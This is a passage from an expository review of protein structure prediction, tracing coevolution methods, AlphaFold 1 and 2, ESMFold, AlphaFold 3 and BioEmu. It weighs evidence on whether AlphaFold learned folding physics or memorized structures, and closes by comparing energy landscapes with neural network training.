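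The procedure for building structures also limited the accuracy. In a preprint of the same work, *3D Protein Structure Predicted from Sequence* (Marks, Colwell and colleagues, 2011), the errors were between 1.9 and 4.2 ångströms even when the team gave the procedure correct contacts from experimental structures. Better contact predictions alone would therefore not have been enough to match experiments.

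Still, the result changed what researchers could expect from sequence data. If a protein's family was large and varied, even fairly inaccurate contact predictions could narrow the search through conformations enough to find the right fold for proteins larger than most methods could handle.

### AlphaFold 1

The next gains came from neural networks trained on proteins with known structures to recognise patterns in these coevolution data. By 2018, several groups had moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* names three programs that did this at CASP13: RaptorX-Contact, DMPfold and the first AlphaFold, which performed best.

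AlphaFold 1 used a type of neural network designed for recognising images. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* reports that it had 220 blocks of layers and 21 million parameters, and was trained on roughly 29,000 proteins. Its inputs included coevolution features calculated from the alignment. For each pair of residues, the network predicted a probability for each range of distances, which contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction of whether they are in contact. It also predicted the angles of the backbone.

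The program then turned these probabilities into an energy function for that one protein. A probability P(d) for a distance d becomes an energy through its logarithm:

V(d) = −ln P(d) + ln P_ref(d)

P_ref is a general reference distribution that removes what one would expect of any pair of residues. Summing V over all pairs gives an energy that is low when a structure has the predicted distances. According to *Deep Learning in Proteomics*, the team added terms for the backbone angles and terms from Rosetta that stop atoms from overlapping. The team then adjusted the angles step by step in whichever direction lowered the total energy, a procedure called gradient descent.

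AlphaFold 1 searched for structures by gradient descent, which always goes downhill and so would get stuck on the rugged landscapes described by spin-glass theory. It gave results similar to a more elaborate search that assembled fragments, which suggests that the learned energy functions were smooth and sloped towards one structure. If so, AlphaFold 1 in effect built a funnel for each protein out of data, though this funnel need not resemble the protein's physical energy landscape.

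According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, AlphaFold 1 had a median GDT of 58.9 on the hardest CASP13 targets, where earlier methods had been stuck at about 40. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports summed scores of 52.8 for AlphaFold and 36.6 for the next group. Despite this large improvement, a typical prediction for a hard target still fell short of the GDT of 70 that corresponds to the right overall fold.

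### AlphaFold 2

For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind replaced the whole system. AlphaFold 1 summarised the alignment as statistics, predicted distances from them and then ran a separate program to find a structure. The distances often conflicted, and only the separate program could reconcile them. AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input and outputs the atoms' coordinates. Because a single network does everything after the alignment, training can use the error in the final coordinates to adjust the parameters of every earlier step.

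*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program works. It first searches databases for relatives of the target protein and aligns their sequences. It can also use the structures of relatives as templates. The network then keeps two tables. The alignment representation has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, and the pair representation has an entry for every pair of residues. Each entry is a list of numbers that the network updates as it runs.

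#### The Evoformer

The first part of the network, the Evoformer, updates the two tables in 48 successive blocks. Much of it uses attention, in which each entry collects information from other entries, with weights that the network calculates from the data. This lets residues that are far apart in the chain exchange information as easily as neighbours. Earlier programs used image networks that worked mostly on nearby entries, an approach less suited to proteins than to photographs.

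Information also passes between the tables. To update the entry for residues i and j in the pair representation, the network multiplies every number in the alignment entry for i by every number in the entry for j, and sums each product over all the sequences. If the entries were labels for the amino acids, this sum would be the table of pair counts that direct coupling analysis starts from. AlphaFold 2 instead learns what to put in the entries, and it repeats the calculation in every block. The pair representation in turn influences which residues exchange information within each sequence.

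Other updates work on triangles of residues. In any real structure, if residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 10 ångströms apart. A table of separately predicted distances can easily break this rule. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries that connect both residues to a third. These updates encourage consistent distances but do not guarantee them.

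#### The structure module

The second part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle with its own position and orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and rotates them in several rounds. The triangles don't have to stay joined in a chain as they move. This looks unphysical, but it lets the network adjust every part of the protein at once, without moving everything further along the chain whenever one residue moves.

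The calculations give the same structure however the protein is turned in space, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. It also predicts the angles of the side groups and a confidence score for each residue. Training compares the predicted atom positions with the real ones many times, each time after lining up a different residue. This penalises errors in the positions of atoms around each residue, including mirror images.

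The last step adjusts the structure with a physical force field. Jumper and colleagues found that this fixed unrealistic bonds and clashes but did not improve accuracy.

#### Recycling and training

The network then feeds its output back into itself and runs again, usually three more times. This recycling markedly improves accuracy and adds little training time.

Training on the Protein Data Bank alone gives high accuracy, and Jumper and colleagues improved it further with a method called self-distillation. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences, most of which had no known structure. They kept the highest-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the real structures. The new network's inputs were cropped proteins and smaller alignments, so it could not easily reproduce the earlier predictions.

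They also hid or changed some residues in the alignments and trained the network to restore them. To do this well, a network must learn how residues in a family depend on one another, which the couplings of a Potts model also describe.

### Results at CASP14

Across 87 protein domains, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. For all atoms, including the side groups, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. For every group, these figures exclude the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each domain, so they somewhat understate the error. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives a median GDT score of 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest ones.

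The network was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains that had no close relatives in the training data and whose structures were newer than any in it. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms for full chains, which are harder to predict than single domains because the domains must also be positioned correctly relative to one another.

*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored a GDT below 70 on five of about 100 targets. Three of these were parts of larger complexes, and AlphaFold 2 had learned to predict single chains. The structures of the other two were determined by nuclear magnetic resonance. They may be less accurate than crystal structures, or they may record something different from what the network learned, since most structures in the Protein Data Bank are crystal structures.

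AlphaFold 2 is also less reliable when the alignment contains few sequences. This is a problem for proteins with few known relatives and for designed proteins, which have no evolutionary history. Even so, the network predicted Orf8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, with a GDT of 87 from a few dozen sequences. In the two families where Morcos and colleagues varied the number of sequences, direct coupling analysis needed about 250 before nearly all its top predictions were correct. One protein can't establish a general rule, but the difference suggests AlphaFold 2 was using more than the coevolution in the alignment, presumably patterns it had learned from known structures.

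### After AlphaFold 2

Other groups quickly adopted the same ideas. DeepMind first released only a 30-minute presentation of the method, and Minkyung Baek and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory used it to develop a similar network, RoseTTAFold. Physics Today reports that RoseTTAFold would have had an average score of about 80 on the hardest CASP14 targets. *Machine learning meets physics*, Levine and Tu's introduction to a 2024 collection of papers, reports that most entrants in CASP15 in 2022 used some form of AlphaFold's ideas. DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

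ESMFold, from researchers at Meta, replaces the alignment with a language model, a network trained on millions of separate protein sequences to fill in hidden residues. It is much faster because it doesn't have to search for related sequences, but on average it is less accurate than AlphaFold 2 with a good alignment. Much of the information still comes from evolution, but through the language model's parameters.

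AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, extended structure prediction to more kinds of molecules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes it as predicting the joint structures of proteins, DNA and RNA, small molecules and ions. AlphaFold 3 generates a structure with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in steps. Many image generators use the same technique.

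Complexes remain harder to predict than single chains. According to Physics Today, residues in different molecules don't always mutate together, especially if the molecules come from different species, such as a virus and its host. Levine and Tu also list proteins with no single structure among the remaining challenges.

### How much did earlier theory contribute?

The physicists Levine and Tu ask how far behind structure prediction would be today if nobody had worked on the computation of protein folding until the era of AlphaFold. They accept that nobody can know, but think that theory played an important role.

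Levine and Tu recall a seminar in the late 1980s at which Terry Sejnowski presented a neural network that predicted helices and strands. It performed poorly enough that many of the physicists in the audience saw no reason to give up their usual methods. Levine and Tu name four things that changed over the next 30 years: computing power, learning techniques, data and theory. The fastest computer in 2024 was some 500 million times faster than the fastest of about 1985. The Protein Data Bank grew from about 1,000 structures in 1990 to over 200,000. Transformers, which are networks built around attention, appeared only in 2017.

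The case for theory rests largely on coevolution. Direct coupling analysis, which came from statistical physics, showed that sequence alignments contain enough information to determine many folds. AlphaFold 1 relied on earlier work for its coevolution features, its potential and Rosetta's terms against clashes. AlphaFold 2 also has geometric knowledge built into it. Baek told Physics Today that almost every component "is based on some physical insight", and gave the triangle rule as an example.

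The opposing argument is that AlphaFold 2 dropped most of this and improved greatly. It has no Potts model, no general energy function and no simulation of the chain folding, and the one step that uses a physical force field adds no accuracy. John Jumper, who led the project, had begun by simulating molecules from physical laws. *Folding Into Greatness* (Mihai, 2025) reports his view that stacking one approximation on another could not give an exact result, and that with AlphaFold 2 his team had moved "entirely to the machine learning side of the fence". *Chemistry Nobel Awarded for an AI System That Predicts Protein Structures* (Ball, 2024) also describes AlphaFold as bypassing the need to simulate folding.

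Much of the disagreement comes from treating several kinds of earlier work as one. Landscape theory, with its funnels and ratio of Tf to Tg, supplied no identifiable component of AlphaFold 2. The geometry in the network applies to any set of points in space and doesn't depend on a theory of folding. The Potts model is the strongest example of a contribution from physics, but it is a method for separating correlations and contains no theory of how chains fold.

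Studies of correlated mutations in related sequences predate the maximum-entropy approach to proteins, which Marks and colleagues date to 1999. Morcos and colleagues cite a 1987 study of correlated substitutions in viruses related to tobacco mosaic virus and a 1994 study of correlated mutations and contacts. Levine and Tu therefore go too far when they say that the idea of using related sequences arose among theorists. King also credits the statistical methods that biologists developed in the 1990s and 2000s to find and align related sequences. AlphaFold 2 still needs these methods before its network can start.

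Without the Potts model, a network might have learned to separate direct from indirect correlations itself. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that Transformers trained to restore hidden residues in effect learn their own Potts model. But someone would first have needed a reason to build a large network around alignments, and the results of 2011 provided a good one. The theory probably saved years of work, though it may not have been necessary. RoseTTAFold's developers got most of the way to AlphaFold2's accuracy with only an outline of its method, but they belonged to a laboratory with decades of experience in structure prediction, so their success is not a clear counterexample.

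The data were much harder to replace. *Starting at Go* (Rothman 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental structure determination. Most of the experimenters wanted to understand particular proteins, not to collect training data. The Protein Structure Initiative was one important exception. From 2000 to 2015, it deliberately chose proteins that would fill gaps in the known range of structures, partly to give predictors better templates. By the end, according to the biophysicist Vincenzo Carnevale in *Physics Today*, researchers were finding hardly any wholly new kinds of structure. A network trained on the accumulated structures therefore had examples of nearly every kind of fold it would have to predict. Without those examples, neither the Potts model nor a better network could have come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

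## Has AlphaFold learned how proteins fold?

AlphaFold 2 can recognise well-folded structures even without information about related proteins. There is much less evidence that it reproduces the route a chain takes as it folds, and it usually misses the second structure of proteins that have two. DeepMind trained it only to predict final structures, so anything else it learned about the energy landscape is a by-product.

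### Ranking structures without related sequences

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function and needs the multiple sequence alignment only to search for a low-energy conformation. On their account, coevolution in the alignment puts the network in roughly the right region of a learned landscape, and its later layers then move downhill to the nearest low point. By "energy" they mean a function that has its best value near the native structure and generally tracks the probability of each conformation. They do not claim that it equals the physical free energy.

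To test the idea, they replaced the usual template with a decoy and gave the network the target's sequence but no alignment. They blanked out the decoy's amino acids because the network became overconfident when the template's sequence closely matched the target's. They also removed most of the side-group atoms because these would have revealed the sequence.

If a decoy suits the sequence, the network's output should stay close to it and have high confidence. Roney and Ovchinnikov combined these signs into one score:

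score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output)

pLDDT is the network's confidence in the local arrangement of the residues, and pTM is its confidence in the overall shape. TM measures how similar two structures are and equals 1 when they are identical.

They tested the score on 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The average rank correlation between a decoy's score and its real similarity to the native structure was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a neural network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. Without a template or an alignment, AlphaFold 2's own predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could accurately rank structures that it could not find by itself.

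AlphaFold 2 may have trained on some of these proteins, so a second test on targets from CASP14 was important. For each target, the decoys were the 150 most accurate structures that automatic servers had submitted. The score identified good decoys significantly better than any method entered in CASP14's category for estimating accuracy.

Among these decoys, AlphaFold 2's score behaves like a funnel-shaped energy landscape, and a smoother one than Rosetta's energy function. This comparison is an inference, since Roney and Ovchinnikov did not measure ruggedness or Tf/Tg.

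They also used the score to search for structures. One copy of AlphaFold 2 turned an arbitrary sequence into a candidate structure, and another copy scored that candidate against the real sequence. They then adjusted the arbitrary sequence step by step to raise the score. For 50 of 123 proteins, the result was clearly better than AlphaFold 2's prediction from the real sequence alone. In some other cases the search got stuck on poor structures, but these had low scores. This fits their hypothesis, because the scoring still worked when the search failed.

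*Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, a commentary by Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani on the work, concluded that AlphaFold predicts structures in a way that reflects the physical interactions between amino acids. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a score can rank structures well without reproducing their actual energies. The decoys were also all attempts at a folded structure, so the test did not show whether AlphaFold scores unfolded or partly folded chains correctly.

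### Do its intermediate steps resemble folding?

In the preprint *AlphaFold2 knows some protein folding principles*, Chang and Perez (2024) tried to examine the learned landscape away from the native structure. They first gave AlphaFold 2 a single sequence, with no alignment or template to guide its search. They then fed each predicted structure back in as a template for the next prediction until the structure and the model's confidence in it stopped changing. They compared the successive structures with what experiments and simulations had found about the folding of six small proteins.

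Two of these, protein G and protein L, have the same overall shape, but protein G first forms the hairpin at the end of its chain, while protein L first forms the one at the start. AlphaFold 2 produced the hairpins in the right order for both, and for a mutant of protein G that forms the other hairpin first. For ubiquitin and an SH3 domain, the regions it produced early also matched those that form early in experiments.

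Chang and Perez describe the general pattern as "local first, global later". The early structures mostly contained contacts between residues close together along the chain, and these brought more distant residues near enough to touch. This agrees with the finding that proteins with a low contact order fold faster. One consistent error was that helices formed too early. In simulations, most helices in these proteins become stable only when they pack against the rest of the structure.

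They then ran the procedure on 7,418 proteins of 30 to 250 residues from the Protein Data Bank. It came within 3 ångströms of the native structure for around 20 per cent of those below 50 residues, but for less than 5 per cent of those above 100. One long protein it succeeded on was a 368-residue piece of fibronectin, made of four similar domains. The least stable domain, at about 1.2 kilocalories per mole, folded last, after a neighbouring domain with a stability of about 6.1.

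Chang and Perez got a different result when they used ProteinMPNN, a network that designs sequences for a given structure, to make 20 new sequences for each of the six proteins. AlphaFold 2 mostly reached the intended structure after a few predictions, with no visible intermediates. Chang and Perez acknowledge that it misses intermediates in designed proteins even when it should find them.

The study's predictions agree with experiment only qualitatively. Chang and Perez point out that experiments on intermediates rarely give atomic detail, and that no single measure exists for scoring a predicted pathway. They also can't say why the method works for some sequences and not others, or how best to combine the network's internal recycling with their own repeated predictions.

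A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison with a simple method. Gō models, which contain little more than the shape of the native structure, also reproduce much of the order in which proteins fold. A network that had learned only which shapes are common might do the same. The protein G mutant is better evidence, because its folding order changed while its shape stayed the same, but it is a single case.

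Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, did include simple comparisons. They collected 170 proteins with published folding experiments, 90 two-state and 80 that fold through intermediates, which they call multistate. They modified seven prediction programs to save the structure at each stage, and DeepMind supplied similar trajectories for AlphaFold 2. They classed a trajectory as two-state if the protein's helices and strands all came together at about the same point.

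They used AUROC to measure how well each program separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen two-state protein has a larger share of two-state trajectories than a randomly chosen multistate one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chain length alone | 0.739 |
| RoseTTAFold | 0.669 |
| EVfold | 0.658 |
| trRosetta | 0.631 |
| DMPfold | 0.622 |
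| SAINT2 | 0.608 |
| RaptorX | 0.602 |
| Rosetta | 0.560 |

The figures for SAINT2 and Rosetta come from 10 trajectories per protein, and the others from 200. Every program did better than chance, but none did better than a prediction from chain length alone. AlphaFold 2 had only one trajectory per protein, too few for this measure. It classified about 61 per cent of the proteins correctly, averaged over the two groups, compared with 66 per cent for chain length.

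Outeiral and colleagues also compared the trajectories with the folding rates of 79 two-state proteins. A program that followed the real folding process should reach the folded state later in its trajectory for proteins that fold more slowly. AlphaFold 2 showed a weak tendency to do this, with a correlation of −0.23, but they could not rule out chance. Some other programs, including EVfold and Rosetta, showed the opposite relationship. Chain length again predicted the rates better than any program. It also predicted them better than contact order, which had appeared to be a much stronger predictor than length in the original study of twelve small proteins.

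For 11 proteins, hydrogen exchange experiments had shown which parts were folded in an intermediate. EVfold identified the contacts in these intermediates slightly better than chance, with 54 per cent accuracy, while RoseTTAFold was worse than chance at 45 per cent. AlphaFold 2's intermediates had little in common with the experimental ones for seven of the nine proteins compared. Many of the structures the programs passed through were also physically impossible. Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of those from AlphaFold and RaptorX, which did best on this check, had too many overlapping atoms.

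These results are good evidence that AlphaFold 2's normal calculation does not follow the folding process, and there is little reason why it should. An alignment gives the network evidence about contacts between distant parts of the chain from the start, whereas a real chain has to bring those parts together first. Chang and Perez removed the alignment, so their results could reflect what the network has learned about sequences. But Outeiral and colleagues show that a method can easily beat chance on folding data without learning anything about folding, and nobody has tested the single-sequence method on a comparable scale.

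Outeiral and colleagues note some problems with their data. Two-state folding is an imprecise category, laboratories disagree about how some proteins fold, and the pathway can change with temperature or acidity. Some of the errors may therefore come from comparing a program's predictions with experiments done under the wrong conditions. These problems would make a modest signal harder to detect, but they apply equally to predictions based on chain length, which still did better.

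### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins, such as the bacterial protein RfaH, switch between two structures with different helices and strands. One domain of RfaH is a bundle of helices until the protein binds to RNA polymerase and a particular DNA sequence, when the domain refolds into a sheet. An accurate energy function should give low energies to both structures, so fold-switching proteins test whether AlphaFold has learned more of the energy landscape than its lowest point.

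Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 fold-switching proteins. Both structures of each protein were already in the Protein Data Bank, and probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. A method succeeded on a protein if, for each of the two structures, at least one of its predictions matched the part of the chain that changes.

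| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard version | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which hides parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Reaching the combined total took more than 280,000 predictions. For AlphaFold 3, the team supplied the binding partners that trigger the switch wherever the server allowed, but this helped little. In 56 of the proteins, earlier work had found coevolution signals for both folds, yet AlphaFold 2 still missed one of the folds in 35 of these, so missing information in the alignments does not fully explain the failures.

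AlphaFold 2's confidence did not reliably identify correct structures. About 30 per cent of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither known fold, but among the most confident predictions the share was nearly 70 per cent. Selecting confident predictions therefore removed correct alternative structures and kept wrong ones.

Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to the two real structures of each protein. It picked the more stable one 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This is consistent with the earlier result, because most decoys in that test differed far more in quality than two real folds of the same protein do. The two folds can differ in free energy by as little as a kilocalorie or two per mole. AlphaFold 2's score can separate good structures from bad ones, but it does not seem accurate enough to rank two good ones.

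Some of the switches also depend on conditions that AlphaFold 2 does not take as input. Sa1, a designed protein of 95 residues, changes fold with temperature. Without the temperature, a method can't determine which fold is stable, however accurate its energies are. It could still produce both folds, which Chakravarty and colleagues counted as success.

They tested seven more proteins whose alternative structures were not available when the networks trained, and AlphaFold succeeded on one. Five of the seven were distant relatives of RfaH, and AlphaFold succeeded on the one most similar to RfaH. AF-cluster produced both folds for four of these five, but the helical versions had very low confidence. It also produced helical versions of two relatives that do not switch folds. For Sa1, almost 99 per cent of AF-cluster's predictions had one of the protein's two folds and none had the other.

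The seventh protein, BCCIPα, is less clear evidence. Experimenters solved its structure while it was attached to another protein, and nobody has shown that it switches folds. AlphaFold predicted that it has the quite different structure of BCCIPβ, which shares 80 per cent of its sequence. BCCIPα may take that structure when it is alone, in which case AlphaFold missed only one of its two forms.

Chakravarty and colleagues argue that several of AlphaFold 2's successes come from memorised structures. Their best evidence is the switching domain of RfaH. They gave the network that domain's sequence alone, and all 25 of its first outputs, taken before any recycling, were helical. But in experiments the isolated domain folds into a sheet, so a correct energy function should have favoured the sheet. The helical form was probably in the training data as part of the whole protein. For the whole protein,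 the alignment indicated the sheet, and the first prediction contained it. The domain then became more helical with each recycling step, even though the information in the alignment had not changed.

Another case is XCL1, a human immune protein that has one fold as a single chain and another as a pair. None of the methods predicted the paired form from coevolution, but AlphaFold 2 produced it from the sequence alone.

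Chang and Perez treat a correct prediction from a single sequence as a sign that AlphaFold 2 has learned some folding principles, while Chakravarty and colleagues treat it as a sign of memorization. For proteins that may have been in the training data, a correct prediction fits both explanations. The wrong helical prediction for RfaH is stronger evidence for memorization. But AlphaFold 2 also folded many designed sequences, which it could not have seen, so it is not simply looking up sequences. It seems to have learned to associate kinds of sequence with structures like those in its training data, which works well until a new protein does not follow the usual association.

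Memorization can still help find alternative structures. The companion note to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports that randomly sampling the related sequences may reliably predict some fold-switching proteins. But this would mostly recover folds the network has already stored, so it is less promising for discovering new ones.

### Looking inside the networks

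All of these experiments infer what a network has learned from its outputs. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead examined the calculations inside the folding trunk of ESMFold, the predictor that replaces the alignment with a protein language model. The trunk is the 48 blocks of layers that turn the language model's output into information about the structure. Like AlphaFold 2's Evoformer, it keeps a table of pairs of residues. It also keeps a list of numbers for each residue.

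Liu and colleagues mainly used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a large set of activations as a few active features from a long list. These features are often easier to name than the original activations, each of which can take part in many unrelated calculations. For single residues, the list had 8,192 features, and only 16 could be active at once. They trained the autoencoders at five depths in the trunk, then had a language model label 8,567 features based on the residues or pairs that activated each one most strongly.

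Simple classifiers trained on the language model's values, with and without the trunk's features, show what the trunk adds. Its features raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.954 for predicting which residues touch, and from 0.873 to 0.959 for predicting whether two paired strands run in the same direction. They added nothing to predictions of which residues are buried, and almost nothing to predictions of active sites. The language model already contains most of the information about individual residues, and the trunk adds information about how they fit together.

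Liu and colleagues then traced how features at one depth in the network influence deeper features. One link ran from a feature for leucine, an oily amino acid, to a feature for contacts between distant parts of the chain. This makes biochemical sense because leucines tend to be buried in the core, where such contacts form. They judged about 73 per cent of the links consistent with known biochemistry. They rejected others, such as a link from glycine and histidine to disulfide bridges, which only cysteine can form.

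Checking whether a link between features makes biochemical sense is a loose test, because it is easy to find a biochemical reason for a link after seeing it. One link was accepted partly because exposed residues "tend to pair". A stronger check removed a feature and measured the effect on the feature it supposedly influenced. The effect was 1.42 times as large as that of a matched control, so the links have some causal basis, but the difference is modest.

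The named features mostly describe geometry, such as contacts, strand pairing and helix spacing, which the trunk had to calculate to predict structures. They show where ESMFold represents the final structure. Liu and colleagues did not look for energies or folding routes, and their results don't show that the network contains either. AlphaFold 2 may also work differently from ESMFold, because it takes an alignment directly as input.

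In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) reduced and slightly blurred the weights in successive blocks of the Evoformer, then examined the resulting structures. As more blocks were disturbed, contacts in ubiquitin broke in the order that unfolding experiments had established. Random changes of the same size broke the chain apart instead.

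This is weak evidence for a learned landscape. It comes from a single-author preprint that covers only three proteins. The preprint used small alignments because larger ones suppress the effect, and Mehta leaves open what would happen at the normal size. As with the Gō models, the order in which contacts break could follow from the protein's shape. None of the five versions of AlphaFold 2 recovered the missing fold of KaiB, a bacterial clock protein that switches folds. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed structure, the five versions gave five different landscapes.

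### Bringing the landscape back

Researchers have used landscape theory to make AlphaFold 2 produce the motions that it normally misses. Guan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting protein conformational motions using energetic frustration analysis and AlphaFold2*, worked with Peter Wolynes, now at Rice University. They started from local frustration, which compares the energy of a contact in the native structure with the energies of alternatives at the same place:

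F = (average energy of alternatives − energy of native contact) / (spread of alternatives)

This is a local version of δE/ΔE, the depth of the native structure relative to the ruggedness. A contact with a clearly positive value is minimally frustrated, and one with a clearly negative value is highly frustrated. Frustrated regions are often the ones that move, because the protein loses little stability when their contacts break.

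Guan and colleagues gradually strengthened the signs of frustration in the sequences they gave AlphaFold 2. For the enzyme adenylate kinase, the predictions moved through a series of structures that agreed with experiments and simulations. The method also produced alternative structures for KaiB and a protein that binds the sugar ribose.

This combines the two approaches usefully, since landscape theory indicates where a protein is likely to move and AlphaFold 2 provides realistic structures. Three proteins are too few to show how often the method works. Memorization could also explain some of the success, since Chakravarty and colleagues reproduced all of AF-cluster's predictions for KaiB from single sequences. A test on proteins whose alternative structures appeared after training would show whether the method works without memorization.

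Another approach is to train a network to produce the whole ensemble, which is the set of conformations a protein takes and how often it takes each one. AlphaFlow does this by retraining AlphaFold 2 to generate varied structures. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes BioEmu, a Microsoft Research model. In addition to structures, BioEmu was trained on experimental measurements of protein stability and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular simulation, neither of which AlphaFold 2 had. BioEmu can generate thousands of independent structures per hour on one graphics processor.

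Lewis and colleagues report that BioEmu predicts relative free energies to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole of the values from long simulations and experiments. This error is small compared with the stability of a typical folded protein, but it matters when two structures are almost equally stable. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the ratio between two structures by a factor of about 5, so if the predicted ratio is 50:50, the true ratio could be 84:16.

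BioEmu learned these energies partly from simulations that calculate the forces between atoms, so errors in those forces carry over to its predictions, although the experimental measurements can correct some of them. Its samples show which structures occur and how often, which makes it better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting alternative structures. But the samples are independent of one another, so they do not show how fast the protein moves between structures as it folds, or in what order.

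### Does prediction amount to understanding?

In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, an opinion article in PNAS, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) compare AlphaFold's patterns to Mendeleev's periodic table, which chemists used for decades before quantum mechanics explained it. They also draw a parallel with astronomy, where Kepler found compact laws in Tycho Brahe's observations and Newton then explained them. In their view, the Protein Data Bank supplies the observations and deep learning supplies the patterns, but the physical theory has yet to come. They liken AlphaFold's predictions to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows the ending but not the reason for it.

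The evidence on pathways supports this criticism. But the comparison with Mendeleev and Kepler is too generous in one respect, because AlphaFold 2's patterns are spread across 93 million parameters. The periodic table fits on a page and Kepler had three laws, so later physicists could see exactly what they had to explain. Liu and colleagues have begun to extract patterns from a network similar to AlphaFold 2, but most of the links they could confirm were already familiar to biochemists.

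The history of protein folding also doesn't follow the order that Chen and colleagues describe, because a general theory came before the accurate patterns. More than thirty years before AlphaFold 2, landscape theory explained how natural proteins can fold quickly. We still lack a theory that starts from physical forces and explains why a particular sequence has its particular structure.

Chen and colleagues suggest a starting point for such a theory. A folded chain has to form hydrogen bonds along its backbone, which it can do by building helices and strands. They calculate that this limits a single protein domain to at most about 10,000 possible arrangements. Hen lysozyme has around ten helices and strands. If each could be either a helix or a strand, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before counting the different ways to connect them. A limit like this would help explain why a finite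 archive could contain nearly all the patterns that AlphaFold needed.

It would not explain which sequence takes which arrangement. For example, AlphaFold 2 missed the three-helix bundle fold of the protein Sa1, even though the archive already contained that fold for a related sequence.

A 2024 paper argues nearly the opposite, that AlphaFold 2 is a better-reduced description of folding than the best physical theories. On this view, a scientific theory is valuable because it compresses many facts into a shorter description, and AlphaFold 2 does that without equations that people can read. AlphaFold 2 has certainly predicted far more structures than simulations have, with far less computation per protein.

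AlphaFold 2 does not compress the known protein structures by much. Suppose a typical structure in the Protein Data Bank has 300 residues, and four angles are enough to describe the shape of each residue. The 180,000 or so structures known in 2021 would then contain about 216 million numbers, or a little over two for every parameter in the network. Many of these structures are near-duplicates, so the real ratio is lower. By this rough estimate, AlphaFold 2 has enough parameters to memorise a great deal. Its accuracy on structures it had not seen is better evidence than compression that it has found general regularities.

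The claim also depends on what needs describing. AlphaFold 2 describes which structure a sequence takes much better than landscape theory does. In tests by Outeiral and colleagues, the number of residues alone predicted whether a protein folds in one step or several better than the programs they compared. Landscape theory uses a handful of parameters to describe properties that AlphaFold 2 was not built to predict, such as how stability and ruggedness affect folding speed.

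AlphaFold 2 removes one of landscape theory's main limitations. Folding-rate calculations that need the native structure as an input can now use a predicted one, so researchers can try them on many more proteins. The contact strengths would still have to come from stability measurements or another model.

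## Do statistical theories of neural networks stand where landscape theory stood?

Statistical theories of neural networks resemble landscape theory in what they can predict. They describe typical behaviour across many networks, such as how the best training settings change with size, but they don't identify what any one network has learned. Networks and proteins themselves are less alike. Training a network is like folding a protein in some ways, but networks have no clear counterpart to the native structure, and no known process plays the role that natural selection for fast folding plays in proteins.

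### Comparing folding with training

Hodas and Stinis (2018), in *Doing the Impossible*, compared training with Levinthal's problem. A network with 8,000 weights, tiny by current standards, would have more than 10³⁸⁰⁰ possible settings even if each weight could take only three values, so random search could not find a good one. They attribute proteins' funnel-shaped landscape to evolution and find it plausible that networks have local funnels too.

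However, their experiments measured how much information the first and last layers share in networks that recognise handwritten digits, rather than mapping a landscape. Adding a shortcut between these layers raised the shared information at the start of training, and networks with the shortcut were largely trained after one pass through the data. This is evidence that a network's design affects how easily it trains, but not that its landscape is a funnel.

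The table gives the comparison in more detail. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives a similar mapping for weights, loss and temperature. The rows on the native structure and natural selection are inferences.

| Protein | Neural network | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Conformation | One setting of all the weights | Sound |
| Energy | Loss | Sound, although people choose the loss and the training data |
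| Folding | Training | Partly sound |
| Temperature | Randomness in the training steps | Loose |
| Energy barrier between conformations | Rise in loss between two solutions | Loose |
| Native structure | The particular mechanism a network has learned | Loose |
| Natural selection for fast folding | Nothing known | Missing |

Weights and loss correspond well to conformations and energy because, in both systems, one number depends on a great many variables and the system tends to move towards lower values. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by

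new weights = old weights − η × gradient

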